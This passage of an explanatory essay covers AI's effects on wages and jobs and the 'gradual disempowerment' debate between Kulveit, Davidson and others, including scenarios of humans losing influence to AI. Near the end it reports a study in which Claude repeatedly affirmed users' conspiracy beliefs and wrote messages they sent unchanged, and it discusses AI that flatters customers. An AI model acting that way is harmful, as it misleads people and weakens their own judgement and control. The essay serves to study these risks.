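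This evidence has a serious weakness. Rich families have had to buy most of these services from people because no machine could provide them. A parent who pays for a private tutor may want a human tutor or just want the child to pass the exam, and spending data from before general AI cannot show which. Imas's example of Starbucks, which hired more baristas after deciding it had automated too much, has a similar problem, since customers may simply have wanted faster service or a nicer café.

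The sector would not need to be enormous to support everyone. Suppose national income grew tenfold, people spent a fifth of it on work they wanted from a person, and 60 per cent of that spending went on wages. Total wages, as a multiple of today's national income, would be:

10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2

Wages were about 58 per cent of American national income in 2019. If machines could do every task, the economy grew tenfold, and people spent 12 per cent of their income on human work, workers as a group would earn roughly twice as much as they do now. If people spent only 2 per cent, total wages would be about a third of today's. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth.

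The number of jobs also depends on how many customers each worker can serve. Chess and concerts show that people will pay to watch people, but one performer can entertain millions. A nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, so a lasting preference for human nurses would support far more jobs than a preference for human singers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Imas whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of an economy in which machines could do all the physical work too. That would be difficult if a few owners received most of the income, because they could not personally use enough haircuts and dinners to employ everyone else. These services could employ many more people if most people had money to spend.

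Imas says his argument fits rich countries best. Poorer countries that make standard goods for export could lose that work before their citizens were rich enough to buy many personal services. Imas does not expect the labour share to stay where it is, but he thinks demand for human involvement would stop it from falling to zero. Restrepo disagrees because he treats a missing human touch as a defect that enough computing could overcome. The two differ over whether buyers want what a good therapist does for them or want the therapist to be a person.

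Society could also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when machines could do every task. But if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, a defendant might reasonably object to being tried by a human.

### What employment figures show in 2026

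So far the clearest effects are on young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They find no economy-wide displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. They find no similar gap among older, more experienced workers.

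The 19 per cent gap compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, for instance, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. The gap could also come entirely from employers hiring fewer beginners. It has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, so it is unlikely to be a brief fluctuation.

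Other causes may account for some of it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A 2025 version of the study still found a gap after allowing for changes at individual firms, so a downturn at a few employers probably cannot explain the whole gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

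The French evidence is partly similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause.

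The American and French results resemble English bootmaking, which shrank mainly because young men stopped entering the trade. Today's young people may do as well as the women who became secretaries instead of telephone operators, depending on what other work they find, which a gap in exposed occupations does not measure. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* stresses that this research is at an early stage.

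Small effects now would also be consistent with several very different futures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice among the economy's ordinary ups and downs. The employment data also come from a period when AI could not do every task, so they cannot show how general AI would affect wages.

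### How fast institutions could let it happen

Firms and governments may take much longer to use AI than companies take to develop it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. An AI might design a promising drug in a day, for example, but the clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them.

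The researchers also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this pattern, because a computer can check a proof but not whether the question was worth asking. If the gap lasts, people will keep open-ended work for longer than the mathematical results suggest. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

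Slow institutions would be more likely to delay machines replacing people than to prevent it. The delay would still let some workers retire before their jobs changed, unless their workplace switched overnight, as telephone exchanges did. In Korinek and Suh's model, it would also allow more time to build the machines that keep workers scarce.

In Korinek and Suh's 20-year AGI scenario, a government that began holding back automation in year 14 could keep wages growing instead of collapsing. The economy lost little output at first, but eventually gave up almost everything that full automation could have produced. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they want institutions to use that time to reform, and they oppose protecting existing arrangements for their own sake.

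## Whether people can keep work and still lose influence

When electronic computers arrived at Langley, Dorothy Vaughan kept a skilled job but lost her authority over other people. A person has a role when somebody wants them to do something, and has influence when what happens depends on their decisions. A rough test of influence is to ask what would change if the person said no. The British king has a role nobody else can fill, since every new law needs his formal assent, but he has no real power to withhold it.

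Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence simply because companies, governments and individuals keep making choices that look sensible at the time. This could happen without a sudden takeover or an AI that seeks power.

### Why societies serve people at all

In this account, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and societies have always needed people's labour and cooperation to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

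Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of United States GDP. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because someone pays for her work. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their power as customers. Employers would no longer fear strikes. Managers would also let AI choose suppliers, investments and staff, because rivals who did so would decide faster. Firms and students might stop investing in skills even before AI could replace them, which would make people less useful and speed up the change.

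Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence made states more responsive. A government that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a willing army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator has to consider that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces, where commanders would have strong reasons to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper systems. It is unclear whether anyone would build a weapon that could refuse orders as a soldier can.

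The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and they have less need to listen to anyone else. But Norway was already an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests oil money does more harm where people already had little power. These countries test only part of the argument, because even a government with plenty of oil needs people to run its ministries and police.

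The argument about culture is that ideas and customs have until now needed people to spread them, so a custom that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear along with them. The Shakers, an American religious group, forbade sex and have dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, an idea that was ruinous for people could still spread widely.

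Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies could easily be prompted to behave the same way. This cultural pattern did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

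### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the different parts of society may not correct one another. If AI takes people's wages, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. In their view, this would only shift the burden, because people would depend on the government for money and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

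Jan Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that critics answer a problem in one system by relying on another. They expect the state to protect people from the economy, and culture and democratic institutions to protect them from the state. When he points out that culture may drift too, they look for a solution in economics or government. He accepts that each answer is reasonable on its own, but thinks they all fail because all of these systems would depend less on people.

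This is a fair warning against relying on any single protection, but the same links could also help people. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is one of the most detailed replies, points out that people start with control of all three. People who kept their wealth could use it to keep control of culture and government. The argument therefore needs a reason why people would first lose a large amount of influence in at least one of the three.

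### Being rich without having much influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live very well but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs.

Suppose that people receive the whole of an economy's income, which is 100. AI then makes the economy 100 times as large, and people's income doubles. Their share is now:

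200 ÷ 10,000 = 2 per cent

People could become twice as rich and still give companies little reason to consider them when deciding what to produce. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists there now have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

In the absolute version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and it stops being profitable to maintain the supply chains that people rely on for food and other necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. This claim is much stronger than the relative version, because it requires everyone with any remaining power to be unwilling or unable to set aside the tiny fraction of the economy's output that would keep people alive.

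*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a related distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by weakening their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment could be disenfranchisement without much incapacitation, which would make it easy to miss. People could live comfortably and spend their time as they liked, yet have almost no say in where their society was going.

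Letting AI make decisions does not by itself mean losing influence. An airline passenger does not fly the plane but still chooses the destination, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likewise argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. A government that uses AI to draft its laws would not meet that definition if it could dismiss the system and return to human drafters, but it would come closer if no human drafters were left.

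### Ownership, votes and law

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. Wages may disappear, but somebody will own the machines, and by default the owners are people. If AI systems are not paid, all income goes to people. If they are paid, competition between easily copied systems could push their wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, which would leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax what they earn. If AI systems received 90 per cent of all income and governments took half of that for people, people would have:

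10 + (90 × ½) = 55 per cent

People could therefore end up with 2 per cent only if AI systems were allowed to own or control most of the economy and nobody taxed them effectively. Kulveit and colleagues say little about how that would happen, which is a gap in their argument.

But ownership would protect people very unequally. Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. Someone who owns nothing may notice little practical difference between a few billionaires making the decisions and a network of AI systems making them. Who decides still matters a great deal for humanity's future and for which remedies might work, since voters have taken power from rich people before.

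In the discussion below Davidson's essay, Kulveit replied that owners have property only as long as a state enforces their rights to it. He also argued that people can own something in name but have no say in how it is used. For example, Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king can no longer spend it as medieval kings could.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI was guillotined. British monarchs gave up the rest of their power peacefully after seeing what happened to those who resisted. That seems right, and it makes the fall of the monarchy more like a takeover than a slow drift. Britain's landed aristocracy is a better example of gradual loss. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong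 position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, they lost it to other people, and many stayed rich.

To spread ownership, Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give each person some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People's income would then not depend on a new government decision every year. A later government could still confiscate the investments, and this would be more serious than a similar theft today, because someone living entirely on returns from AI companies, unlike a worker who loses her savings, could not earn more.

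Retired people are the best everyday evidence that votes can protect those whom employers no longer need. They do little paid work, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. But they vote alongside workers who expect to retire themselves and whose taxes the government needs. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if nearly all voters did little paid work.

Davidson thinks that if companies learn to make AI reliably truthful and helpful, presidents and chief executives will at least have good advisers that warn them when they are about to lose control. Keeping such systems out of government might even be a mistake, given how badly people often govern.

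Kulveit answered that we have to ask whom the AI would be helping. Companies and governments will build the most capable systems, so those systems will probably serve the institutions that built them. If a government's AI served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had no practical way to change. Davidson replied that officials could foresee this and change the AI's goals. Neither has shown which outcome is more likely.

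### Competition and resistance

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to hurt anyone who refuses to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase will lose business to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in command may fear losing a war.

Competition may well push people out of day-to-day decisions, but it need not take away their ownership or final control. Davidson points out that an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Only a few companies and countries lead in AI, so their leaders could agree on limits, and repeated dealings with one another would make cheating easier to punish. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that does not do what people want).

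He then tried to make the strongest case against his own view and found it more convincing than he expected. In the scenario he described, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and they treat warnings as attacks on their own side. A commenter who had worked on the original argument added that leaders might fail to agree because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperating, and that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI took over afterwards.

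The sociological objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens a loss of influence but omitting feedback that would slow it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects future conflict between groups whose livelihoods depend on AI and groups it has displaced. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union, for instance, protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI.

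His term "social singularity" means a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI. This change could come before the technology and might even prevent it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the change would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to think that people would keep their influence, because resistance often fails. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and the textile machines stayed. Hollywood writers won limits on AI, but they did so when the studios still needed them to come back to work. If influence comes from being needed, people have the best chance of winning such fights before AI can replace them. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress a revolt, which could strengthen the existing order for decades.

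That also weakens Davidson's suggestion that we could deal with the problems as they appear. A slow change gives people time to learn what is going wrong, and AI could help them find solutions, but over the same years people may be losing the power to impose those solutions.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's loss of influence with new statistics, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI can own, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent individual people's interests. They expect the restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have a reason to evade any limit that greatly reduces output, and countries that adopt such a limit may fall behind those that do not. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan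 for preventing the loss of influence.

### What people's conversations with AI show

Most of this debate concerns future AI, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people are already giving up control in their own lives. The study used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. It counted a conversation as disempowering if it led someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

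A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In one severe pattern, Claude repeatedly told users they were right to believe that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next message.

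Such cases were rare. The most common severe type, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

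The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people who sent messages Claude had written said afterwards, "it wasn't me."

The true rates could be higher, because people who regret taking advice may never go back and say so. They could also be lower, because if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. In the researchers' check, more than 95 per cent of the classifier's answers were within one level of human ratings, but the scale had only four levels, and this measure counted "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

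In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend is hard to interpret because users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also gave higher ratings when they had apparently come to believe something false, but lower ratings when they had acted against their values, which they often regretted. This somewhat supports the worry that customers will reward AI for flattering them. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model that companies use to train AI on human preferences, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

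None of this measures influence over society. The study looked at single conversations with one company's product, so it could not follow people over time. Under its definition, an unemployed voter who understood that her vote no longer mattered, and who still acted on her own values, would count as fully empowered. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is different, describing it as more permanent and more structural.

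They suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI works alone, people who use it will compete with people who do not. If those who let AI make their judgements get more done, they could win the jobs, and important work would reflect their values less and less. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of its four authors, also helped write the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

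### What the older cases say about influence

Records of past automation measure jobs much better than influence. A census shows how many women were telephone operators or secretaries, but not whether a secretary could change anything at her office, so even a complete record of jobs and pay would not settle whether people can keep work and still lose influence.

Machines took over one trade at a time, so people who lost bargaining power in one could hope to regain it in another. Officials, police officers and soldiers were also all still human, so these cases cannot show what happens to people's influence when machines can also do the work of government.

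Musicians are the clearest evidence that influence can come from being needed. Their recording ban of 1942 was unpopular, but it succeeded because record companies could not do without them. Cinemas could, and the musicians' earlier campaign against canned music had failed despite its popularity. British coal miners had a similar experience. Their strike in early 1974 led Prime Minister Edward Heath to call an election, which he lost. Margaret Thatcher's government built up large stocks of coal before the strike of 1984, and the miners went back to work a year later without an agreement.

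But being needed has never been enough on its own to give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people, who had almost no power over them. Factory owners needed their spinners but still set the pace of work. Workers gained influence when they could refuse to work, act together and survive without wages long enough to hurt their employers. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore more convincing when they say that losing economic importance would weaken people than when they treat that importance as the main reason societies serve people. Law, organisation and moral argument must also have contributed a lot.

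Jobs that survive because buyers want a person might give people much less power than the jobs lost to automation. A famous singer who refuses to perform can disappoint her fans and cost a promoter millions, but the British coal miners who went on strike in 1974 could disrupt the country's electricity supply.
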